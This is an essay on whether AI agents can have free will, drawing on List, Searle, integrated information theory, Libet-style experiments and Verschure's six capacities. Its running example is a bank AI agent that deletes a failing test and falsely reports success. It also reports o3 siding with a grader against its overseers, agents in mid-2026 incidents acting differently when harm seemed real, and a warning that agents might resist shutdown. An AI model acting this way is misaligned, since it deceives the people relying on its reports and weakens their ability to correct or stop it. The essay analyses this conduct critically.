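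Brain chemistry weakens the comparison further. Dopamine, serotonin and similar substances reach many neurons at once and change how they respond, so the same wiring can behave differently from hour to hour. Mitchell points out that anyone who has been even slightly drunk knows how physical changes to the brain alter choices. By contrast, a bank's server should make the same lending decisions whatever the temperature of the room.

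### What List's argument needs

A brain runs software, in the ordinary sense, if it carries out a program we could write down separately and run on something else. It has an agent level if many different neural states amount to the same belief or intention, and we need beliefs and intentions to explain what the person does. The claim that the brain has an agent level is much weaker. For example, a company, which List also counts as an agent, can keep the goal of entering a new market while its staff and offices change, but nobody would look for a program that it runs.

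There is good evidence that different neural details can produce the same result. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. More than 400,000 versions produced a normal rhythm, and some of these had very different synaptic strengths. This shows that nervous systems can have multiple realizability without having portable programs. It doesn't show that anything in the circuit is an agent, because a stomach rhythm is not an intention.

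Multiple realizability also comes in degrees. The committee member's intention to vote yes could probably survive the loss of a few neurons or a slightly different pattern of firing, but that doesn't mean silicon could realize the same intention. Showing that the brain is not a computer therefore wouldn't affect List's argument about people, but it would weaken any argument that computers can have free will because brains are computers too.

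### Does a mind need biology?

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to write answers that read like a native speaker's. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules wouldn't either. He thought brains produce minds through their specific biology, much as stomachs digest food. A simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to think.

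A common reply is that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only the hardware. This fits List's view, since he attributes free will to the agent that a computer implements, not to the device. The reply shows that Searle looked for understanding in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that the implemented agent understands anything. Searle's comparison with storms is also open to question, because simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A simulated addition is an addition, and a simulated chess move can win a real game. Choosing, as List defines it, looks more like these activities than like a storm, because it consists of beliefs and goals guiding action. But Searle would deny that symbols in a program could be beliefs, and the program's behavior can't settle whether he is right.

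Searle later argued, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), that something runs a program only relative to someone who interprets it that way. He reasoned that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the steps of a word processor. If so, saying that the brain has a software level would be trivial, because everything has one.

The tests for difference-making causes answer this well. Pressing a different key on a real computer makes a different letter appear. Nothing in the wall plays the key's role, and anyone who matches the wall's molecules to a program has to invent a new match after every change. Whether a brain runs a particular program is therefore an empirical question, even if someone has to choose the terms in which to ask it.

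In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth also connects mind to biology, but his subject is consciousness. He doubts that computation is enough for it and thinks it depends on our nature as living organisms. Even if he is right, people still have an agent level, since they are alive. His view would count against free will in computers only if free will required consciousness, and List's three conditions don't include consciousness. List told Horgan that he keeps the two concepts separate, though it might turn out that most or all agents with full free will are conscious.

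### Free will in the causal structure

Integrated information theory poses a more direct challenge, because its supporters have their own account of free will. They start with features of experience, such as its unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another in a way that gives the whole causal powers beyond those of its parts. They measure this with φ, which is roughly how much of that power would disappear if we cut the system at its weakest point. If we can cut it without losing any, φ is zero.

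Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, compare a circuit of four logic gates with a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. Although the two systems do the same thing, the four gates form an integrated whole, while φ for the computer as a whole is zero. Some parts of the computer, such as its clock and memory registers, have a little φ, but they would have it whatever the computer was simulating. On this account, only an integrated, conscious whole can have free will, so a conventional computer has none, even if it simulates a human brain perfectly.

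Under the theory, an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's, as *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains. The physical connections matter, rather than the function they carry out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even a neuron that isn't firing contributes to the structure.

The theory also doesn't support looking for free will in single neurons. Tononi and colleagues think the relevant units in the brain might be groups of 100 to 1,000 neurons, and they insist that only the person, not her neurons, has alternatives. They describe these alternatives as a fork in the mind rather than in the road. Someone who drives down an empty highway on autopilot, absorbed in music, isn't exercising free will, even if physics leaves two paths open to the car. Conversely, a person's choices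 would still be free even if a computer could one day predict every choice she makes over a few seconds.

Tononi and colleagues' view is close to McCarthy's view that options exist in an agent's own representation of its situation. But McCarthy only requires a chess program to compare its moves, while Tononi and colleagues require it to be conscious of them.

They argue against List that ignorance of the microscopic details can give only an illusion of freedom. But they describe his view as saying that a choice is unpredictable *for the agent*, and his definition doesn't mention what anyone can predict.

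Their own account relies on a very demanding principle, that only what exists in an absolute sense can properly cause anything. In their view, only conscious wholes exist in that sense, so a rock that rolls down a hill and crushes an empty car does not, strictly speaking, cause the damage. This gets around Kim's exclusion argument, because a person's neurons can't compete with her decision as causes if they don't strictly exist. But if the rock caused the damage in the ordinary sense, a program's goal can cause its output in the same sense, and List's condition of causal control requires only that.

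The theory is also hard to test. Suppose two systems answer every question identically, including questions about their experiences, but only one has a high φ. An experimenter who relies on their answers can't tell whether the other lacks consciousness. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that many theories based on causal structure are either unfalsifiable or trivial, and that theories based on function can have the same problem. His argument is a reason to doubt integrated information theory, but not to think that programs are conscious.

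List called the theory promising in his interview with Horgan but noted that there is no consensus about it. If the theory is correct and agency also requires consciousness, the bank's AI agent has no free will on today's computers, however well it plans, while the committee member would keep hers.

### Is there slack in the physics?

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that physics is not deterministic, and that philosophers should therefore stop asking whether free will could exist if it were.

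They also propose that physical systems are never in a perfectly definite state, so the low level always leaves many futures open. They reject a common picture of indeterminism, in which the brain is deterministic except when a random quantum event disturbs it. If many futures are always open, the puzzle is how an organism keeps itself from doing all the things it doesn't want to do. Mitchell's answer relies on his view that the meaning of a pattern of neural activity matters more than its details, most of which get lost as neurons pass signals on.

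Potter and colleagues' evidence against determinism includes Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that a particle can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. It also includes the energy that remains in a system at absolute zero, when we might expect all motion to stop. This is good evidence for quantum mechanics, but it is less decisive against determinism, because pilot-wave theory is deterministic and predicts the same measurements. Potter and colleagues may well be right that physics isn't deterministic, but these observations alone don't prove it.

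If they are right, List's defence against low-level determinism is unnecessary for human beings, but his claim that agency belongs to a higher level is still needed. Potter and colleagues still have to explain how a person controls which of the open futures happens, and they do so in terms of what her neural activity means. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) presents a model of deliberation in which choices are neither determined in advance nor a matter of luck.

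A brain that uses physical slack would differ from a computer, whose designers try to eliminate it. But the slack itself probably doesn't make a system freer. Connecting the bank's AI agent to a source of quantum noise would give it more physically possible futures but no more control over them. Control comes from whatever selects among the possibilities, and a deterministic program can also contain a selector.

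### Libet's clock

Some people think neuroscience experiments have refuted free will. List (2023) answers this challenge in *Mechanical Choices*, a reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore's book of the same name. Moore distinguishes four threats that neuroscience might pose: that our brains determine what we do, that conscious choices are by-products with no effects, that people are nothing more than collections of cells, and that we know our own minds too poorly to choose responsibly. The best-known experiments concern the second threat.

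In 1983, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a spot moving quickly around a clock face and reported where it was when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on their scalps recorded a gradual build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. This began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while the reported urge came about 150 milliseconds before it. The brain seemed to have started preparing about 400 milliseconds before the person decided.

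This result shows that brain activity precedes the *reported* urge. If intentions depend on the brain, we should expect some brain activity to lead up to them, just as reading the proposal leads up to the committee member's decision. The experiment would show that intentions have no effect on movement only if the early activity produced the movement without acting through the intention.

Tononi and colleagues describe two parallel rows of dominoes that start falling from a single push, though they use the example for a different purpose. The fall of each domino in the left row predicts the fall of the next one in the right row but doesn't cause it. If intentions were like the left row, we could stop one without affecting the movement. Libet didn't test whether this was so. He believed people could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, an ability he called "free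 won't".

List told Horgan that the readiness potential may not be a difference-making cause of the movement. To find out, we would need to know how often the same activity occurs without a movement following. Libet's method couldn't show this, because he averaged only recordings of brain activity that preceded actual movements.

In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) model brain activity as drifting up and down at random. A person who already intends to move at some point does so when the activity crosses a threshold. Activity nearly always rises before a crossing, and averaging many of these rises gives a smooth curve like the readiness potential. In the same way, a river's level averaged over the days before each flood would rise steadily, so the curve need not mean that the brain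 was preparing to move.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting participants with clicks and asking them to move as soon as they heard one. If the model is right, responses should be faster when activity is already near the threshold at the time of the click. The fastest responses did tend to follow a slow build-up that began before the click, even though the clicks were unpredictable.

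If the model is right, the brain commits to moving only near the end of the readiness potential, close to when people say they felt the urge, so the early part is not a decision to move. A sceptic might point out that random drift, rather than the person, then determines the exact moment of movement. But Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, and their general intention to cooperate still explains why they moved at all.

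### Wrist flicks and decisions that matter

Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with important ones in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Participants chose between two charities. In some trials their choice could give one charity $1,000, while in others both would receive the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the important ones. Findings about wrist movements may therefore not apply to decisions such as how to vote or whether to commit a crime.

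Tononi and colleagues propose to compare four ways in which the same hand movement could come about. Their theory predicts where the cause would begin in each case:

| What moves the hand | Does the cause begin in the conscious part of the brain? |
|---|---|
| A tap on a tendon | No |
| Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex | No |
| A spontaneous urge, as in Libet's experiment | Yes, but only in a small part of its structure |
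| A decision about which charity should get a donation | Yes, in a large part of its structure |

This would be more informative than timing alone, because it concerns where a movement's cause lies. But nobody can calculate the theory's measures exactly for a human brain, so any test would have to use approximations.

Other researchers have tried to predict *what* people will choose. In a brain-scanning experiment that Chun Siong Soon and colleagues published in 2008, participants pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they liked. Patterns of brain activity predicted which button they would press up to seven seconds before they reported deciding. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2013, Soon and colleagues got similar accuracy about four seconds in advance when people chose between adding and subtracting two numbers.

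Although the seven-second lead is striking, a prediction that is right 60% of the time is weak. If both buttons are equally likely, knowing which one a person will press takes one bit of information, and this signal provides only about 0.03 bits. A slight leaning towards one button would be enough to produce that accuracy, and people can overcome a leaning. The result shows that earlier neural activity influences choices, but it doesn't show that the later intention does nothing.

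Better accuracy alone wouldn't change this. If a scanner predicted the committee member's vote perfectly while she was thinking about the proposal, it might be detecting the reasons that were leading her to vote yes. The sceptic would have stronger evidence if a signal recorded before the debate predicted her vote equally well whatever arguments she went on to hear and whatever she concluded from them. Her deliberation would then seem to have no effect on her vote. None of these experiments found a signal like that.

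Researchers seem to have moved in the same direction. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* reports that many in the field, including some who once denied free will, now doubt the neuroscientific evidence against it. *The Libet Myth* (2026) argues that a wrist flick could never have refuted free will. Neither proves that free will exists, because incompatibilists' worry about determinism never depended on Libet's timings.

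### List's reply to Moore

That worry is the first on Moore's list. Moore accepts that the brain is deterministic, but thinks a burglar could still have stayed at home if two conditions hold: he would have stayed if he had chosen to, and he would have chosen to if he had wanted to badly enough. The second condition is meant to handle cases such as addiction, in which a person may be unable to choose differently however much she wants to.

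List objects that both statements can be true even if staying at home was impossible. In a deterministic world, the nearest possible situation in which the burglar wanted to stay at home badly enough might be one in which the universe began differently, and he could not have reached that situation from his actual past. If there were no possible situation in which he wanted it enough, the second statement would still be true, but only trivially. List thinks this is too weak a basis for saying that someone deserves punishment.

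List wants to keep real openness at the agent level. He argues that it would be arbitrary to decide whether behaviour is determined only at the level of the brain, since we don't regard institutions or ecosystems as less real than electrons.

But part of his objection to Moore applies to his own view, which also requires a different physical past, all the way back to the Big Bang. His better objection is that Moore's alternative requires a burglar who wanted something else, while his own alternative leaves the burglar's thoughts and wishes unchanged.

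List doesn't use this stronger kind of freedom to defend harsh punishment. He thinks offenders are responsible and should put right what they have done, for example by apologizing and compensating their victims. But he sees no good reason to think that making them suffer is good in itself.

### What people find threatening

Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) investigated why determinism in the neurons worries people so much, if it is harmless, in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*. They asked people to imagine that scientists had discovered what completely causes every decision. In one version, neuroscientists traced decisions to chemical reactions and neural processes. In the other, psychologists traced them to thoughts, desires and plans. In both versions, these causes were themselves completely caused by earlier events, so decisions were equally determined.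 But people were more willing to attribute free will and responsibility when the causes were thoughts and desires.

This supports part of List's diagnosis. A description of neurons leaves out a person's reasons, and readers may conclude that her reasons have no effect. But the result is also awkward for List, because people were less troubled by determinism in psychology, which he says would count against free will, than by determinism in the brain, which he considers harmless. Their judgments fit Kokko's amended theory better, since Kokko thinks a person's reasons *should* determine her choice.

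The answers also depend on how concrete the question is. In another experiment from 2007, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. When they asked in general whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. But when the question was about a man who had killed his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible.

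Some philosophers took answers like the second as evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists. Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) challenged this in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*. They repeated two classic studies and found that people who gave apparently compatibilist answers had often assumed that the characters' choices were not determined. These people may think free will requires an open future, and may have read the story as if it had one.

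Others make the opposite mistake. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, describes a finding by Dylan Murray and Nahmias that later researchers have often repeated. Participants say that what people do in a deterministic universe would not depend on their beliefs and values. That doesn't follow from determinism. The committee member's vote could be fully determined by her belief that the proposal would save money, and she would then have voted differently without that belief.

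Participants don't make this mistake about computers. They say a computer's output in a deterministic universe would still depend on its data and code. They also think a person in that universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. Knobe concludes that people see human action as radically different from computing, and that their incompatibilism is real and extreme. He would not redesign the experiments to get more reasonable answers.

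In a discussion below Knobe's article, Sam Murray suspects instead that most people have no concept of determinism unless they have studied philosophy. In work with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, he found that a fair number of participants agreed both that a character would act in a certain way "no matter what" and that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen not to. Knobe thinks people have conflicting intuitions, as many philosophers do. On either explanation, the majority answer in these surveys is poor evidence about whether determinism rules out free will. The contrast with computers is more useful, because it shows that people can understand how a determined system's output depends on its higher-level states but stop applying this understanding when the system is a person.

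## Does it matter that someone else set the goals?

Who set an agent's goals matters more for responsibility than for choice. An AI agent can compare options and act on a goal someone else gave it, just as an employee can. But even if List is right that choosing belongs to the agent level and that deterministic circuits don't rule it out, a critic can still say that an AI agent's choices are not its own, because its makers trained it to want certain things and its users tell it what to do.

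### Borrowed goals

Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?*, a philosopher's essay from November 2026, objects that a program has agency only if its goals don't depend on human aims. The essay starts from Franz Brentano's view that every mental state is about something. It argues that thinking about something is a task, and that a task needs a goal. A book contains words that refer to things, but the book doesn't have the goal of referring to them. The essay accepts that AI agents develop complex subgoals, but argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims people gave them, just as a footballer's subgoal of running past a defender makes sense only because he is trying to score.

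The football example shows that a subgoal depends on a larger goal, but not that the larger goal has to originate in the same agent. The bank's AI agent rewrites part of the loan program to make the tests pass, and that goal guides its work whoever supplied it. An employee with the same assignment would also be pursuing her manager's goal but, unlike the AI agent, she has her own reasons to take the job, such as her salary or pride in her work. A better version of the objection is therefore that the AI agent has nothing of its own that could lead it to accept or refuse a task.

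Whether someone else set an AI system's goals depends on the system. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, later versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the automated grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. People designed the training that produced this tendency, but presumably nobody wanted that result. So a system's makers can cause it to have a goal without choosing that goal.

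In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also give reasons to doubt that AI systems lack mental states, arguing that language models satisfy key philosophical theories of representation, including informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic ones. On a teleosemantic theory, what a state represents depends on its function, and selection can supply that function. Evolution, for example, gave human eyes a function that no human chose. If training can likewise give a network's states their functions, the outside origin of those functions doesn't prevent the states from being about something.

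The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2018), whom List quotes, argues that we should not regard such machines as acting on their own. He sees their agency as part of a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. List's comparison with a hibernating animal addresses who starts the task, but not who supervises it. His example of a robotic pet is a better reply, because its designers might give it the long-term goal of keeping someone company and let it take the initiative in pursuing that goal.

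Nyholm calls the machine a collaborator, which leaves room for it to have some agency, but he denies that it is independent. His description fits the bank's agent well if an engineer reviews every change, and less well if the agent works unsupervised all weekend.

### The professor and the goddess

Philosophers debated implanted goals long before language models existed. In Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, a man called Professor Plum kills someone for personal gain. In every case he acts on his own desires, nobody forces him, and he can respond to reasons. The cases differ only in where his selfish reasoning comes from. We can construct similar cases in which the bank's agent deletes a failing test and reports that it has fixed the bug.

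| Case | Professor Plum | The bank's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists make his reasoning more selfish just before he decides | An engineer steers the network's activity towards finishing at any cost |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him early in life to reason selfishly | A developer deliberately trained the model to put finishing first |
| 3 | His community trained him to reason this way | The grader rewarded finished work, and the model learned to cheat |
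| 4 | Ordinary genes and surroundings made him selfish in a deterministic world | The model picked up the habit from ordinary human text |

Many people would not blame Plum in case 1. Pereboom argues that no two neighboring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility, so Plum isn't to blame in case 4 either. In case 4 he is like anyone else whose genes and upbringing determined what they did, so the same would hold for them. To resist this conclusion, we have to find a relevant difference between two neighboring cases or accept that Plum is responsible even in case 1.

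Alfred Mele's zygote argument has only one manipulator, the goddess Diana. In a deterministic world, she assembles a fertilized egg so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular act 30 years later. She then leaves him alone. If Ernie isn't free, it is hard to see why someone who grew from an identical egg that formed by chance would be.

Like Diana, AI developers set up a system and then let it run. But they lack her foresight, and their models often do things the developers neither intended nor expected.

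Diana's case is a difficult test for List's theory. She could arrange the particles so that Ernie's entire agent-level history is consistent with either of two acts, while the physical details lead to the one she wants. By List's definition, Ernie could have done otherwise, even though Diana made sure he wouldn't.

A developer could do something similar today. A program's random draws depend on a starting number called a seed. The developer could privately run copies of the bank's agent with many seeds, find one that leads it to change the code rather than the application form, and give the bank the agent with that seed. If the bank's inputs matched those in the private run, the agent would be certain to change the code, even though nothing it had found out or wanted ruled out changing the form.

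List could answer that the agent would still be acting on its reasons, since both actions made sense to it. That seems right, but it means an agent can have options in his sense while someone else controls the outcome, and here the developer should be held responsible for that outcome.

### Intention and rewriting

Unlike genes, the neuroscientists in Plum's story intend to change him. But their intention can't be what excuses him, because he would have no more control if a brain tumor had made his reasoning selfish in exactly the same way. Their intention only gives us somebody else to blame. Parents also try to shape their children's values, and we don't usually think that a good upbringing makes people less free.

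Another difference is how easily others can rewrite the goals later. A company can retrain its model or change its instructions in minutes, and nobody can do that to the committee member. But if a surgeon had secretly put a chip in her brain that could change her values, and never used it, her yes vote would still be hers. The chip would make her future less secure, and the surgeon would share the blame if he knew that she was about to do something terrible and could easily have prevented it.

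Developers are often in the surgeon's position. They can easily rewrite a model, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for faults they know about, but it doesn't follow that the model never chose anything.

### Revising one's own goals

The ability to revise our goals may better explain what makes them our own. A lawyer may decide after an illness that she no longer wants to become a partner. Tononi and colleagues think people become more responsible as they perform "self-changing actions", which alter the person who will make later choices. For example, someone who works at becoming more honest has helped to produce her later honesty.

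But the lawyer revised her ambition in light of her other values, which also came from somewhere. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own goals. List rejects such conditions because no human could meet them. If he is right, we should require only that an agent can examine a goal, weigh it against others and give it up.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, makes this ability central. They consider List's three conditions necessary but insufficient, and distinguish three levels:

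- *Functional autonomy:* the system pursues fixed ends flexibly, without moment-to-moment human control. List's conditions require only this much, in their view, and current AI systems reach no higher.
- *Strong free will:* the system can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values.
- *Moral responsibility:* the system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

They argue that strong free will requires consciousness, because a system can't care about values unless things matter to it, and mattering involves feeling. The system must also be capable of emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.

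Revising goals and having feelings are separate requirements. We could test the first by giving an AI agent evidence that its main goal conflicts with something else it protects, and seeing whether it gives up the goal or only changes its plan. A system might revise its goals without feeling anything, unless we define valuing as a kind of feeling, so the claim that consciousness is required needs its own argument.

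Another of the critique's charges is that List treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power. This is mistaken, because causal control is one of his three conditions for free will.

List separates free will from consciousness because other people can, in principle, establish from the outside whether an agent has free will, whereas consciousness concerns what things are like from the inside. He argues that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a person but feels nothing, could meet all three conditions for free will. Conversely, a being that had experiences but never did anything would be conscious but have no free will. If the two usually go together in animals, he regards that as a fact about animals rather than part of what "free will" means.

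List also thinks that moral responsibility takes more than free will, so he and the Sharif philosophers may disagree less about blaming today's AI systems than about which ability to call "free will". List allows for degrees of free will, since a system can have richer or narrower goals, more or fewer options, and more or less control. On his view, an agent that can revise its main goals could have more free will than one that can't, with no sharp line between them.

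### What people say about robots

Public opinion seems closer to the Sharif philosophers. According to their paper, Shepherd (2015) found that people ascribe free will to robots only if they assume the robots are conscious. They also cite a 2019 study by Nahmias and colleagues, which found that emotions such as guilt and pride are central to these judgments. List cites Astobiza (2024) as evidence that the public is broadly sceptical about free will in AI systems.

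These surveys are evidence about the ordinary concept of free will, but they don't show whether a particular machine has it. People might also treat feelings as a sign of a sophisticated mind rather than a requirement for choosing. The findings do suggest a practical danger. If people hold a machine responsible when they think it can feel guilt, a chatbot that writes movingly about its regrets could attract blame that belongs to the company behind it.

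### Six capacities

In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure (2026) uses the term "Gorgian fallacy", after the Greek orator Gorgias, for crediting a system with agency because its words are persuasive. He wants to measure six capacities instead of asking whether a system has free will, and proposes that they are jointly necessary for "Responsible Autonomy". Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates the capacities with a woman who finds a lost wallet.

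| Capacity | The woman with the wallet | Verschure's view of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss | Shallow, because its representations stay frozen after training |
| Endogenous drive | Has needs and goals of her own, such as getting to work on time | Missing, because its goals come from training and prompts |
| Leeway | Thinks of finding the owner, going to the police or putting up a notice | Missing, because it draws alternatives at random from what people supplied |
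| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect and doesn't keep the money | Missing, because it conforms to norms that it can't revise |
| Diachronic integrity | Stays true to her long-standing honesty | A longer memory, but no lasting commitments |
| Experiential ownership | Recognizes the decision as hers | Missing, because it doesn't check intentions and outcomes against a model of itself |

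The entry for leeway looks too harsh. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represented two possible rhymes before writing a line of verse, so its alternatives don't come only from the random choice of a word. Verschure also objects that these alternatives come from human data rather than the system's own history. But the woman, too, learned from other people that the police take in lost property.

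Verschure's account comes closest to the objection from external goals in its treatment of endogenous drive. He thinks a goal belongs to an agent only if it arises from the agent's own needs, as eating arises from hunger. A system without a body could meet this condition if it regulated a deficit of its own.

His leading example of a free act is the refusal of Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator, to leave occupied Paris in 1943. She later died at Dachau. She risked her life for other people, so the needs that make a goal one's own must include social needs, which his theory allows. Evolution and upbringing gave her those needs, and it is not obvious why training could never give a machine a concern for others that counted as its own.

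### Testing the mechanism

In a companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), Verschure proposes tests that start from the assumption that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. A tester disturbs an internal mechanism and checks whether the predicted internal quantity changes before the behavior does. If the behavior appears without the internal change, it counts as mimicry.

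Verschure's theory includes a variable for how much weight an agent gives to social value. Removing that weight should destroy the agent's self-governance but leave its sense of ownership intact. Creating a mismatch between the results it predicts and the results it gets should do the reverse. These tests would provide much better evidence than conversation. But companies rarely give outsiders access to their models' internals, and when nobody can read the relevant state, the verdict is "not identified" rather than a pass or a fail.

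No system has yet gone through the full set of tests. Verschure has applied a behavior-based version of them to two security incidents from mid-2026, one involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. He told Science X that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities. The paper names these as drive, governance and ownership, and gives no verdict on the other three.

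His evidence varies in strength:

- *Drive:* Agents that faced an impossible task judged their own utility to be "near zero", so even shutting themselves down cost them nothing. This suggests that they had no stake in surviving, though Khan's example shows that a free agent may put other things first.
- *Governance:* Malicious uploads fell to zero when the scenario was unmistakably real. Verschure infers that the agents were following a cue rather than a norm of their own. But a person who shoots people only in video games also responds to whether the harm is real, and we count that in her favor.
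- *Ownership:* An agent's written reasoning is partly a product of training to satisfy human readers, so it may not show what controlled the action. That is a reason to distrust the reasoning as evidence of ownership, not proof that ownership was absent.

The three verdicts therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the systems lacked autonomy. That assumption is sensible for someone investigating an accident, but it doesn't establish whether the systems were in fact autonomous.

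Verschure also objects to Pereboom's case in which Plum's community trains him. He argues that it relies on an outdated picture of learning, in which training imposes behavior on a passive creature, and that real learners select what they learn based on their own history and state. Pereboom could agree and point out that, if determinism is true, earlier causes also produced that history and state.

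In the companion paper, Verschure concedes that manipulation is no longer just a thought experiment, because engineers shape the "reasons" of AI systems every day. An indoctrinated agent could pass his tests because they measure whether an agent governs itself by its norms, not how it acquired them. He suggests a further test of whether a norm depends on the experiences that formed it and whether the agent's own errors can change it, but leaves that test for later work.

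Giving AI systems goals of their own could also be dangerous. Verschure warns that an agent that passed his tests might treat being switched off as a threat and resist. He wants the company that deploys it to build in a stop command that the agent can't learn to override.

### Companies and blame

List points out that companies raise the same question as AI systems. Founders, shareholders and laws give a company its goals, and the philosopher Kendy Hess considers the worry that companies are therefore puppets. She answers that a company acts from its own "actional springs" and has its own ways of responding to reasons. If that is right, an agent can make its own choices while pursuing goals that came from outside it.

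When a company pollutes a river, a court can fine the company and also punish the manager who gave the order. The company's responsibility doesn't reduce the manager's. This is a useful model for AI, but it has limits. A fine affects a company because the company has money to lose and employees who care about losing it. An AI agent has no money of its own, and we don't know whether it minds anything.

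The Sharif philosophers worry about "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers say the system made the decision, not them. They want to prevent this by denying that current AI systems have free will in the strong sense. But the excuse is bad even if the system did decide. A hospital that lets an untrained employee perform surgery is at fault, even though the employee chose every cut.

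According to Neuroscience News, Martela thinks some AI agents already have free will and expects moral responsibility to shift from developers towards the AI. He adds that developers must therefore give AI a moral compass from the start. If so, developers remain responsible for how well they do that.

Giving an AI agent its goals doesn't make developers to blame for everything it does. Their blame also depends on what they knew, could have foreseen and could have prevented. In the 2026 incidents, the harm required an open channel that the designers didn't know about, which might partly excuse them. But the safeguards of an ordinary deployment cut harmful behavior more than a hundredfold, which suggests that precautions were available. Verschure concludes that the fault is entirely human for now, but expects this to change as systems become more autonomous.

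If the bank's agent deletes a failing test and reports success, we may be right to say it chose to cheat. To blame it morally, we would also need evidence that it understood why cheating was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. The bank should find out who let the agent check its own work, and whether the developer had seen it cut corners before. Retraining or restricting the agent makes sense whether or not it is to blame, because the same goals could lead it to cheat again.
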